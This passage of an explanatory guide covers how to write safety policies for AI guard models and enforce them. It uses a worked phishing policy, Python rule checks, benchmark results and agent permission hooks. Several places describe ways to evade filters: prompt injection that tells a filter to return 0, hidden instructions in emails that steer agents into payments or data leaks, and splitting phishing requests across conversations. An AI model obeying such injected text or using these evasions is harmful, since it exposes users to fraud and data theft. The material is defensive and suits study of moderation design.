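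Readers can also disagree for reasons that better wording won't fix. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement: readers may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or readers may have different values. Better instructions and quality control help with misunderstanding, and rewriting the policy helps with ambiguity. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view the policy will follow. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides what caused the disagreement.

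The researchers studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They trained a small, transparent model on each person's labels to find which features led that person to call a conversation unsafe. Some people marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, although they were asked to judge only the chatbot's response. A reader who made this mistake with the phishing rule would flag the bank customer's exchange. Other raters thought a chatbot that changed the subject had not responded safely enough. That was a fault in the instructions, which didn't settle the question.

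### The parts of a written policy

OpenAI wrote its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that takes a policy as input, together with ROOST, a non-profit that provides open-source safety tools. They recommend organising a policy like a manual for human moderators, with headings and short clauses, rather than as an essay. It should have four parts:

1. The instruction states what the model must do and the exact form of its output.
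2. Definitions explain the key terms.
3. Criteria list what violates the policy and what doesn't.
4. Examples, four to six in the template, show labelled cases close to the line, on both sides of it.

They advise against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the reader to guess when the rule applies. The policy should send cases that really are unclear to a person, and state which clause takes precedence when two conflict. In their sample policy on spam, an unclear case drops one level of severity, and a message that also involves violence or another abuse comes under whichever policy is most severe. They suggest repeating the output instruction just before the examples, because an unexpected word could break the software that reads the result.

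They suggest a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing. The model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may make it less reliable, and a short one may lack necessary detail. Putting several policies into one prompt also slightly reduces accuracy.

Large platforms' policies are much longer than this. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's. In their tests, general-purpose models applied Bluesky's policy better when given the full text than when given only the names and descriptions of its labels. Bluesky's policy averages only about 270 words for each of its eleven labels, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice from OpenAI and ROOST.

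### The phishing policy in full

The following policy applies that structure to the invented case. It has about 400 words, which is somewhat over 500 tokens.

> **Policy PH: ready-to-send phishing messages**
>
> **Instruction.** Label the assistant's answer. Use the prompt only to understand the answer. Return 1 (violates), 0 (does not violate) or E (a person must decide), then the clause number. If no clause applies, return 0 alone.
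>
> **Definitions**
>
> - *Trusted sender*: a bank, payment service, courier, public body or IT department, real or invented, that the message names as its author.
> - *Secret*: a password, PIN, one-time code or card number. A message asks for a secret if it tells the recipient to send one or enter one through a link.
> - *Ready to send*: usable after changing only names, dates, amounts and links.
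>
> **Violates (1)**
>
> - V1. A ready-to-send message in which a trusted sender asks for a secret.
> - V2. A ready-to-send message in which any organisation gives new bank details for a payment.
> - V3. A corrected, translated or improved version of a V1 or V2 message.
> - V4. Text that completes a V1 or V2 message begun in the prompt.
>
> **Does not violate (0)**
>
> - P1. An assessment of a message from the prompt, even if it quotes the message.
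> - P2. A message that is clearly for training.
> - P3. Fiction or explanation that describes a fraud without a ready-to-send message.
> - P4. A notice that asks for no secret and gives no new bank details.
>
> **Precedence.** P1 and P2 override V1 and V2. V3 and V4 override P1 to P4. A stated purpose, such as fiction or research, does not change the label.
>
> **Escalation.** Return E if the answer depends on a file you cannot see or a language you cannot read reliably.
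>
> **Examples**
>
> 1. A chapter of a novel contains a complete email in which a bank tells customers to reply with their passwords. Label: 1, V1.
> 2. The same email has "[BANK]" in place of the name. Label: 1, V1.
> 3. The user pastes a fake courier notice that asks for a card number, and the answer corrects its grammar. Label: 1, V3.
> 4. The user pastes the same notice and asks whether it is genuine. The answer quotes it and advises deleting it. Label: 0, P1.
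> 5. A fraudster in a story boasts of fooling a bank's customers, and the story gives only the email's subject line. Label: 0, P3.
> 6. A bank's notice warns of a fraud and tells customers to check their accounts in the bank's app. Label: 0, P4.

Examples 3 and 4 start from the same pasted text and differ only in their answers. Example 2 settles whether an email with a blank for the bank's name is ready to send.

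The list of trusted senders is a compromise. It leaves out streaming services and online shops, which fraudsters also imitate, but if it covered every company, V1 would block the ordinary welcome email in which a new business invites customers to log in through a link. V4 works only when the start of the message is in the prompt that the reader sees, so someone who requests the parts in separate conversations will get past it.

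### Revising a clause that readers would apply differently

P2 is the weak clause. Suppose the security officer asks for a training email and gets a complete message in a bank's name that asks for a password, under the heading "For staff training only". One reader returns 0 under P2 because of the heading, while another returns 1 under V1 because a stated purpose doesn't change the label. Both can quote the policy, because "clearly for training" makes the label depend on intention, which the rest of the policy excludes. Attackers could also exploit the clause by asking for the heading and then deleting it.

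The revised clause is:

> P2. A training example in which a note about the warning sign replaces the request for a secret or the new bank details.

A reader now only has to check whether the message contains the request. If it does, it violates V1 whatever its heading. If a note has replaced the request, staff can still learn from the example, but a fraudster would have to write the most important sentence themselves. P2 no longer needs to override anything, since a message without the request doesn't match V1 or V2. The precedence line becomes "P1 overrides V1 and V2", followed by the same two sentences as before.

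Suppose the ten answers that only the first reader flagged in the earlier sample were all training emails of this kind. With the new clause, the second reader would flag them too, so the readers would agree on 95 answers and kappa would rise from about 0.63 to about 0.89. But the security officer would need verified access to get a fully realistic email.

### Exceptions and the SafePyramid benchmark

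A guard model has to apply all these clauses together. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this with policies they have never seen. The benchmark, published in June, has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules. The model must list every rule that the conversation breaks.

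At the first level, a reader can judge each rule separately. Some rules concern things that happened in the conversation, while others are distractors that only share its subject. The second level adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a breach. In one privacy example, a chatbot advises a user on collecting a named person's social media posts. Pressure from an editor triggers an exception that waives one rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers have approved the work. The third level rewrites the rules using invented concepts that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

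The table shows how often models named exactly the right set of broken rules:

| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With unfamiliar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules in a policy | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
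| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the ten general models on the benchmark's main measure, which gives partial credit for near misses. Claude did slightly better on exact matches at the first and third levels, though. Stronger models have come out since, so the best scores today are probably higher.

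These scores would be higher for a filter that only has to block or allow. The conversations break between five and seven rules on average, and a model that found just one of them would correctly block the exchange but score zero on the exact-set measure. A model that found all of them but added one that didn't apply would also score zero. The stricter measure matters when the response depends on which rule was broken, for example if one breach leads to a safe completion and another to a suspension, or when the operator has to explain a block to the user.

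Longer policies also lower the score even when the individual rules are no harder. If a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 rules right in 0.96^16, or about 52%, of cases. With 29 rules the figure is 31%, and with 33 it is 26%. GPT-5.5's results at the first two levels are close to this, so most of its fall from 54.0% to 35.3% could come from having more rules to get right. The unfamiliar concepts did make individual rules harder, since 12.9% is well below 26%. The smaller guard model had trouble with the exceptions themselves. Based on its score at the first level, it should have scored about 18% at the second if only the length had changed, but it scored 2.0%.

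Judging one rule at a time raised the guard model's score at the second level from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model gets each rule with the parts of the policy that affect it and answers yes or no. Part of the gain comes from the researchers having already matched each rule with its exceptions. The method also takes about 29 calls to the model instead of one. The phishing policy would need only four, one for each violation, with P1 attached to V1 and V2.

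At the first level, models often erred by matching keywords without checking who had made a statement or whether the speaker was denying it. At the second level, most models' errors came mainly from exceptions. A common error was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. An attacker could include such a phrase on purpose. The heading "For staff training only" would have been one under the first version of P2.

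Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and other models checked the labels. Experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with over 90% of those labels, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The researchers didn't test people on the same task, and trained moderators might find 33 invented rules just as difficult.

Each exception lets some legitimate users through but gives the filter another judgement to get wrong. Exceptions are still worth including. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to the bare labels roughly halved the share of ordinary posts that models flagged, and improved their F1 score, a combined measure of missed and wrongful flags, by up to 25%. The F1 figures are rough because only 27 of the 1,000 ordinary posts were harmful. The models also had to return only a verdict and a label for each post, which is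 much easier than naming every broken rule, and the users weren't trying to exploit the exceptions.

When two of those models disagreed about whether a post was "rude", one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other its exceptions. An operator can avoid some of these disputes by defining the violation narrowly enough to exclude the harmless case, as the revision of P2 did. P1 has to remain an exception, because an answer that quotes a phishing email does contain a phishing email.

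### Ambiguity in model specifications

The documents that govern a model's general behaviour have the same problems on a larger scale. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values, and collected answers from twelve models. They then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec.

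The judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all had the complete Spec. On 5,000 answers, each pair agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two readers, was only 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 rated the answer compliant on the grounds that it contained nothing false. Claude rated it non-compliant on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. The researchers checked such cases and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the Spec and few from oversight.

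Some requests exposed contradictions in the Spec, which required models to assume the best of users and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a risky question might have come from a genuine researcher, either helping or refusing could break a principle. All five OpenAI models failed the compliance check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where their answers differed most. Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find clauses that need work, though it can also come from flaws in the models. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use, and OpenAI has since revised the Spec.

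In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two legal remedies for unclear rules, telling judges how to read a rule and rewriting it. They started with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, which the company has since replaced, and had five models apply them to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%.

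For the first remedy, the researchers gave every judge the same principle of interpretation. One principle was to read the words narrowly, as a textualist would, and another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose. Without such an instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest on all five rules tested. The models tended to read rules broadly by default, which in a ban would mean blocking more than the author intended. The phishing policy's line "If no clause applies, return 0 alone" is an instruction about how to interpret the rule, and it favours the narrow reading.

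For the second remedy, one model proposed new wordings, and another applied each of them under twelve different principles of interpretation. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two:

| Original rule: the response must | Entropy | Revised rule: the response must | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
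| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

The first two revisions replace a duty with a prohibition, which is easier to check. A literal reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but nobody could say that it promotes torture. The change also alters the meaning, since a model that stays neutral about torture satisfies only the new version. Most of the seven people who compared the selected wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning. The third revision is less convincing, because "prioritize" seems no clearer than "minimize", and the lower score may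 reflect how one model reads the two words. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may still not match what the rule's author wanted.

### The limits of wording

Even a clear policy can give different results when its format changes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied when the same policy was formatted as plain text, XML or JSON. An operator should therefore treat a change of format as a change of policy and rerun the labelled examples.

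Defining a policy's terms may also change a model's verdicts less than the policy's writers hope. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) asked models whether 300 social media posts used slurs as insults or in the friendly sense that some communities have given them. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the task depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. The result is still a reason to check a guard model's labels separately from its explanations, because an explanation can quote the right clause in support of the wrong label.

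Decided cases can replace some of a rule's wording. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that compares a new text with stored precedents and has those that are similar enough vote on the verdict. The operator changes the policy by relabelling precedents. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, models did about as well with past decisions as with written rules (the best model's F1 score was 0.59 with decisions and 0.60 with rules), but using decisions took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Precedents are also harder for a blocked user to read than a page of clauses.

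*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that policies in a prompt are attractive because anyone can edit them, but too unstable to guarantee enforcement on their own. One reason it gives is prompt injection, in which the text under review contains instructions to the reviewing model. A phishing email could end with a line telling the filter to return 0, and clearer definitions would not reliably stop the filter from obeying.

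## Fixed rule checks in code

A rule check is ordinary code that tests a text or an action against a fixed condition. It always returns the same result for the same input. It never treats the text as instructions, so a line in a phishing email that tells the filter to return 0 has no effect.

### What a rule check can guarantee

A rule check can guarantee a property that code can compute from the text or the action, such as "no email goes to an address outside this list." Code that checks every recipient against the list before an email is sent will block unlisted addresses even if a jailbreak has fully succeeded against the model.

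The guarantee holds only if the code is correct and every email passes through it. A check that only tests whether an address ends with the firm's domain name would also accept a longer domain with the same ending. A model that can run commands on a computer may be able to send email without the mail tool. Security engineers call checking every protected operation "complete mediation". Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this is harder with agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools), because one action can affect several tools and outside services.

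However, the property that the code checks is seldom the same as the harm. A check that allows email only to addresses on a list will let through a phishing email to a listed colleague and block a harmless reply to a new customer. Debugging won't fix either error, because the code is doing what its author specified. The operator has to find a property that fits the harm more closely.

Each common kind of rule check has its own version of this gap:

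| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Typical miss | Typical wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or pattern matching | A text | Any matching words | A paraphrase | A warning that quotes the words |
| Hash matching | A file | Match or no match with known files | A new file | A harmless file that someone listed by mistake |
| Allow-list | A link or recipient | Listed or not | A listed site that redirects elsewhere | A new customer's address |
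| Schema validation | Structured output | Valid, or an error | A wrong answer in the right format | A right answer with a stray word |
| Rate limit | An account's recent actions | Under or over the limit | A single harmful email | A firm's newsletter |
| Permission check | A proposed action and the user's rights | Allow, ask or deny | Harm within the user's rights | Legitimate work that nobody foresaw |

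Pattern matching usually relies on regular expressions, a compact notation for describing sequences of characters. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes word lists and regular expressions as perfectly repeatable and nearly free to run, but unable to catch anything their patterns don't literally contain. Normalising the text first helps a little, because it stops capital letters, extra spaces and invisible characters from preventing a match.

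A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single byte of the file completely changes a cryptographic hash, so a match is near-certain proof that two files are identical, but a slightly altered copy won't match. Perceptual hashes give similar images similar codes, so they can recognise a resized or recompressed picture, though they occasionally match two unrelated ones. Either kind could find a known malicious attachment, but they aren't much use against phishing emails that a model writes from scratch each time.

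Schema validation checks that output has the required form. Under the phishing policy, code can reject any label other than 1, 0 or E, and it can reject a 1 that cites P3, because P3 is a permission. It can't check whether a correctly formatted 0 is the right label. A rate limit doesn't depend on what the text means either. It would slow down an account that sends 5,000 emails an hour, but a fraudster can spread the same emails over many accounts.

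### The phishing check in Python

The following code flags an answer that names a listed bank, asks for a password or similar secret, and contains a link. The bank names are invented.

```python
import re
import unicodedata

BANKS = ["northgate bank", "harbour savings"]  # lower case, to match below
# A verb of asking, then a secret within 40 characters in the same sentence
ASKS = re.compile(r"\b(enter|send|confirm)\b[^.!?]{0,40}"
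                  r"\b(password|pin|card number)\b")
LINK = re.compile(r"\bhttps?:")                # the start of a web address

def normalise(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)  # unify variant letter forms
    text = "".join(c for c in text              # drop invisible characters
                   if unicodedata.category(c) != "Cf")
    return " ".join(text.lower().split())       # lower case, single spaces

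def check(answer):
    text = normalise(answer)
    bank = any(name in text for name in BANKS)
    asks = bool(ASKS.search(text))
    link = bool(LINK.search(text))
    return bank and asks and link               # True means "flag"
```

The table shows the result for four short texts, where "[link]" stands for a full web address:

| Text | Bank | Asks | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Bank: your account is locked. Enter your password at [link]. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flagged, correctly |
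| Northgate Bank closes early on Friday. Opening hours: [link]. | Yes | No | Yes | Passed, correctly |
| Staff training: never enter your password through an emailed link. Northgate Bank's advice: [link]. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flagged, wrongly |
| Northgate Bank: your account is locked. Sign in at [link] to unlock it. | Yes | No | Yes | Passed, wrongly |

The code converts the first text to lower case and finds "northgate bank", then "enter", then "password" six characters later, and finally the start of the link. The training handout contains the same sequence, and the code ignores the word "never". The last text asks the reader to sign in, which requires a password, but it doesn't use the word "password".

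Simple fixes for both errors could create new ones. If the operator exempted any sentence that contains "never", a fraudster could easily evade the check by adding that word. Adding "sign in" to the pattern would catch the last text, but also every help page that links to a bank's website and explains how to sign in.

The code is also narrower than the written policy. It would miss the policy's first two examples, an email that tells customers to reply with their passwords and the same email with "[BANK]" in place of the bank's name. Customers can reply without a link, and "[BANK]" isn't on the list. The check is still a useful stopgap because the operator can add a sentence from the leaked email within minutes to stop exact copies.

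### The names ChatGPT could not output

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't output the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how ChatGPT stopped partway through an answer, deleted what it had written and displayed an error message. The news site 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. A request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also produced the error. A simple match on the prompt would have missed the reversed letters, so the code probably checked the answer.

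Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the errors to a hard-coded filter that probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the list, so the reason for blocking each name is partly guesswork. OpenAI did say that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block.

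The harm was a false statement about a particular person, but the filter checked only for the characters of a name. It therefore affected everyone who shared the name, so a teacher with a David Mayer in class couldn't have got help sorting the class list. A false story that referred to Hood only as "the mayor" would presumably have passed the filter. The names also caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API.

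The filter also let strangers interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of a maths equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could use a blocked name in the same way to prevent ChatGPT from reading its pages.

### Permission checks before a tool acts

Rule checks are more reliable for actions than for prose, because an action has definite parts, such as a recipient or an amount of money. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook, which is code that runs before every tool call and blocks the tool until the code returns a decision. The hook is part of the software around the model, so even if a jailbreak causes the model to request that an email be sent, the request still has to pass the hook. Several agent products already have one, including Anthropic's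 Claude Code.

In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor. Its system intercepts each request between an agent and its tools and checks it against rules written in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. Staff can write the rules in ordinary English and have them automatically converted to Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A mistake in that conversion would apply to every request, so someone should check the converted rules.

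*Agentao* (2026) expresses the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T is the set of tools, A is the arguments of the call (for an email, the recipients and the text), Σ is the current state of the run, and P is the policy in force. "Prompt" here means to ask for confirmation. The policy has several layers, including absolute safety checks that come before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override them.

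A permission check could enforce the earlier compromise for the security officer, which lets a verified firm create realistic training emails addressed only to its own domain. The code would allow the call if every recipient's domain exactly matched the firm's and deny it otherwise. Someone who hijacked the officer's account could still phish the firm's staff, but not the bank's customers.

*Trident* (2026) gives a similar example. An office agent may send email within its company and to vendors on file, and may pay those vendors up to $5,000. An attacker who hides an instruction in an incoming email could still get the agent to share an attendee list with the whole company or make an extra payment, since the limits allow both. *Trident* therefore has a language model write narrower limits for each task, based on the user's request. These fit the harm better but, unlike the administrator's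 fixed limits, depend on a model's judgement.

In *ActGov* (2026), a language model labels features of a tool call, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed. An attacker can't get a call approved just by telling the model to approve it, but a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

The result of a correct check can also become outdated before the system acts on it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a recipient's details change, or the user withdraws approval, while a message is queued. The operator should therefore repeat the check when the message is sent.

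Opening a link is an action too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address, which can include private data. An attacker could get an agent to put details from a conversation into the address, and they would leak as soon as the agent opened it. Limiting the agent to a list of well-known sites isn't enough to prevent this. According to AINews, OpenAI's reason is that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

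OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, instead looks for information from the conversation that a link would send to a third party. When it finds some, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to try another way. Checking whether private data would leave the conversation tracks the harm much more closely than checking whether a site is well known.

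### Rules engines that call a model for unclear cases

An operator with hundreds of rules needs software to manage them. The chat service Discord developed a rules engine called Osprey and later released it as open source through ROOST, the non-profit that helped write OpenAI's guide to guard models. Osprey reached version 1.0 in early 2026. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that it processes over 50 million events a day in services such as Bluesky. That is nearly 600 a second, so running a large language model on every event would be expensive.

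Staff write rules in SML ("Some Madeup Language"), a restricted form of Python. According to the *SML Rules Guide for AI Agents*, each rule states a condition, and the engine checks that all the data types are correct before using the rule. When an event, such as a new post, a message or a login, meets the condition, the engine can attach a label or return a verdict. The documentation of AT Protocol, the technology underlying Bluesky, states that rules can also call language models and other classifiers.

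OpenAI recommends using fixed rules alongside its own guard model. Fixed rules work well for keywords and numerical limits but poorly for satire and coded language, so Osprey can call the guard model for ambiguous cases only. Osprey records which rule called the model, which policy category the model chose and the reason it gave. Staff can look up the decision if a blocked user complains.

For the phishing check, a rule might call the guard model whenever an answer contains both the name of a listed bank and a link. All four sample texts would go to the model, which could classify the handout as harmless and the request to sign in as harmful. Most ordinary answers contain neither feature and would skip the model. The email that asks customers to reply with their passwords would also skip it, because it has no link. Calling a model this way can correct a fixed rule's wrongful blocks but not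 its misses, because the rule never sends the missed texts to the model.

Programmable guardrail toolkits, such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, let developers write similar logic around a chat model. Developers can set which checks run on a prompt or an answer and what happens when a check fails. Mazza and Levi object that the questions for the language model in such hand-written programs stay fixed even when they don't match the policy.

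Their own system, SCOPE, generates the program from the written policy. It breaks the policy into narrow questions for a small language model and writes Python code to combine the answers. One test policy requires a customer-service agent to pass a case on once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. The small model can judge whether two messages concern the same problem, and the code counts how many times the customer has raised it. Other models then write cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy, and SCOPE revises the program to handle them.

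On four tasks, the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored between 0.38 and 0.60 when given the policy directly, and between 0.78 and 0.87 with SCOPE's programs. The results were also more consistent. On one task, two open-weight models running a SCOPE program changed their answers at least once in five runs for 5–7% of the examples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 without a program. But GPT-5.5 remained more accurate on two of the four tasks, and the full datasets had only 163 to 371 examples each. A strong language model labels the new cases, so if it misreads the policy, the finished program will repeat the mistake.

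### Policies translated into logic

Some policies consist almost entirely of conditions that code can compute. An airline's baggage fee, for instance, depends on facts such as the weight of a bag. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used a language model to translate such policies into formal logic. For each question, a second model extracts the relevant facts without seeing the policy, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements) applies the rules. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the share of correct answers was:

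| Policy | Policy in the prompt | Policy in logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers and salary limits | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

The method helped most with the airline's rules, where it also used about a tenth as many tokens. The tax result was 31% for all four models, which suggests that the fault lay in the translated policy rather than in the facts the models extracted. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps.

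Workplace conduct showed no systematic gain, because the rules were simple and the difficulty was in judging what had happened. The phishing policy has the same problem. Once a model has decided that a message is ready to send and that it asks for a secret, V1 is trivial to apply, so a solver would add very little.

AWS sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with a written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

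1. A language model turns the policy into variables and logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct.
2. By default, three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the translations. If they don't agree, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous.
4. If they agree, the solver checks whether the conclusion must be true, must be false or could be either under the policy.

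In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, with a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. In the low season, a senior pays (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75, and a chatbot says that a budget of $35.40 isn't enough. But visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 and are worth a dollar each. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, which raises the pre-tax price to $38.125, but credits that cost $9 can cover $15 of it. The total is (23.125 + 9) × 1.10, or about $35.34. The solver found this combination, while two Claude models wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

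AWS's launch announcement from August 2025, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, makes the service sound much more accurate than it was in An and colleagues' main test, where its overall accuracy was 42.4%. The 99% probably refers to what An and colleagues call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A program that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. The service's soundness in the test was 99.4%, since only 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, but it approved just 14.9% of the correct answers.

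The results depend on how cautious the settings are. With one translation instead of three, the service approved 28% of the correct answers but also 27 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging with extended reasoning and no solver, approved 55% of the correct answers and 49 wrong ones. An and colleagues defend the cautious setting for industries such as finance, where a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. In a test on real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

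Human review of the translated rules helps too. For one airline's refund policy, it raised the approval rate for correct answers from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated the two wrong approvals, though the test covered only 62 decisions. The automatic translation had missed an exception. One clause denied refunds to anyone who didn't take a flight that operated, but a later one granted them to passengers the airline had refused to board. The review took several hours. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools added in June 2026 that automate some of these repairs.

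The service is poorly suited to stopping jailbreaks. It takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* notes that it works only in English, can't check an answer while the model is still writing it, and doesn't protect against prompt injection. The service also reports problems without blocking anything, so the operator's code has to act on the result.

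Even a verdict of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables represent. In AWS's example, a student claims they can hand in homework late because they have a doctor's note, but the note is fake. The service might approve the claim if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine.

Readers may also infer more than a statement logically implies. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that logic checks therefore systematically miss misleading claims. For example, "If you reply today, your account will stay open" is true even if nobody was going to close the account, but a worried customer will probably take it as a threat.

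## Classifiers for prompts and answers

A rule check can find a bank's name and the word "password" in a text, but it can't distinguish a phishing email from a warning that quotes one. A classifier trained on examples of both often can. It outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1.

### From a written policy to a block

Developers usually turn a policy into a score by training a classifier. People or other models label thousands of examples according to the policy, and training adjusts the classifier until violations score high and permitted texts score low. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common. If every phishing email in the training data mentioned a bank and no harmless text did, the classifier could learn to flag any text that mentions a bank.

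Ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block the answer. If the threshold is 0.80 and an answer scores 0.93, the code blocks it. Training data usually contain a far larger share of violations than real traffic does, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of such answers break the policy. The operator therefore has to find a suitable threshold by testing.

A classifier's possible mistakes depend on which part of the exchange it reads:

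| | Input classifier | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The prompt, including earlier messages | The answer |
| Can act | Before the model starts writing | During or after writing |
| The novelist's exchange | A request for a scene, which looks harmless | A complete phishing email |
| The bank customer's exchange | A complete phishing email | A warning, which may quote the email |
| Typical miss | A harmless request that gets a harmful answer | An answer in a code that the prompt set up |

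Neither an input classifier nor an output classifier could apply the whole phishing policy alone, because applying V4 (completing a message) and P1 (assessing one) requires reading the prompt and the answer together. Classifiers that read the whole exchange can apply both, but Anthropic's first system used separate input and output classifiers.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

When a product streams its answers word by word, the output classifier can't wait for the complete text, so it has to score the unfinished answer again after every token.

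Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this. They added a small layer to a language model that converts its internal state after each token into a score. They then trained it to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p_t be the score after t tokens. The training loss is

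λ × (next-token loss) + Σ −[y × log p_t + (1 − y) × log(1 − p_t)]

with the sum running over every token. The bracketed part is small when the score is close to the correct label and grows quickly when the classifier is confidently wrong. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, keeps the model practised at predicting ordinary text, which makes it less likely to overfit the labels.

For the chapter with the phishing email, the scores might develop like this, with a threshold of 0.80 (the numbers are invented):

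| Latest part of the answer | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs about a fraudster at a desk | 0.04 | Continue |
| A greeting to the bank's customers | 0.35 | Continue |
| A claim that their accounts are locked | 0.62 | Continue |
| A request to reply with a password | 0.94 | Stop |

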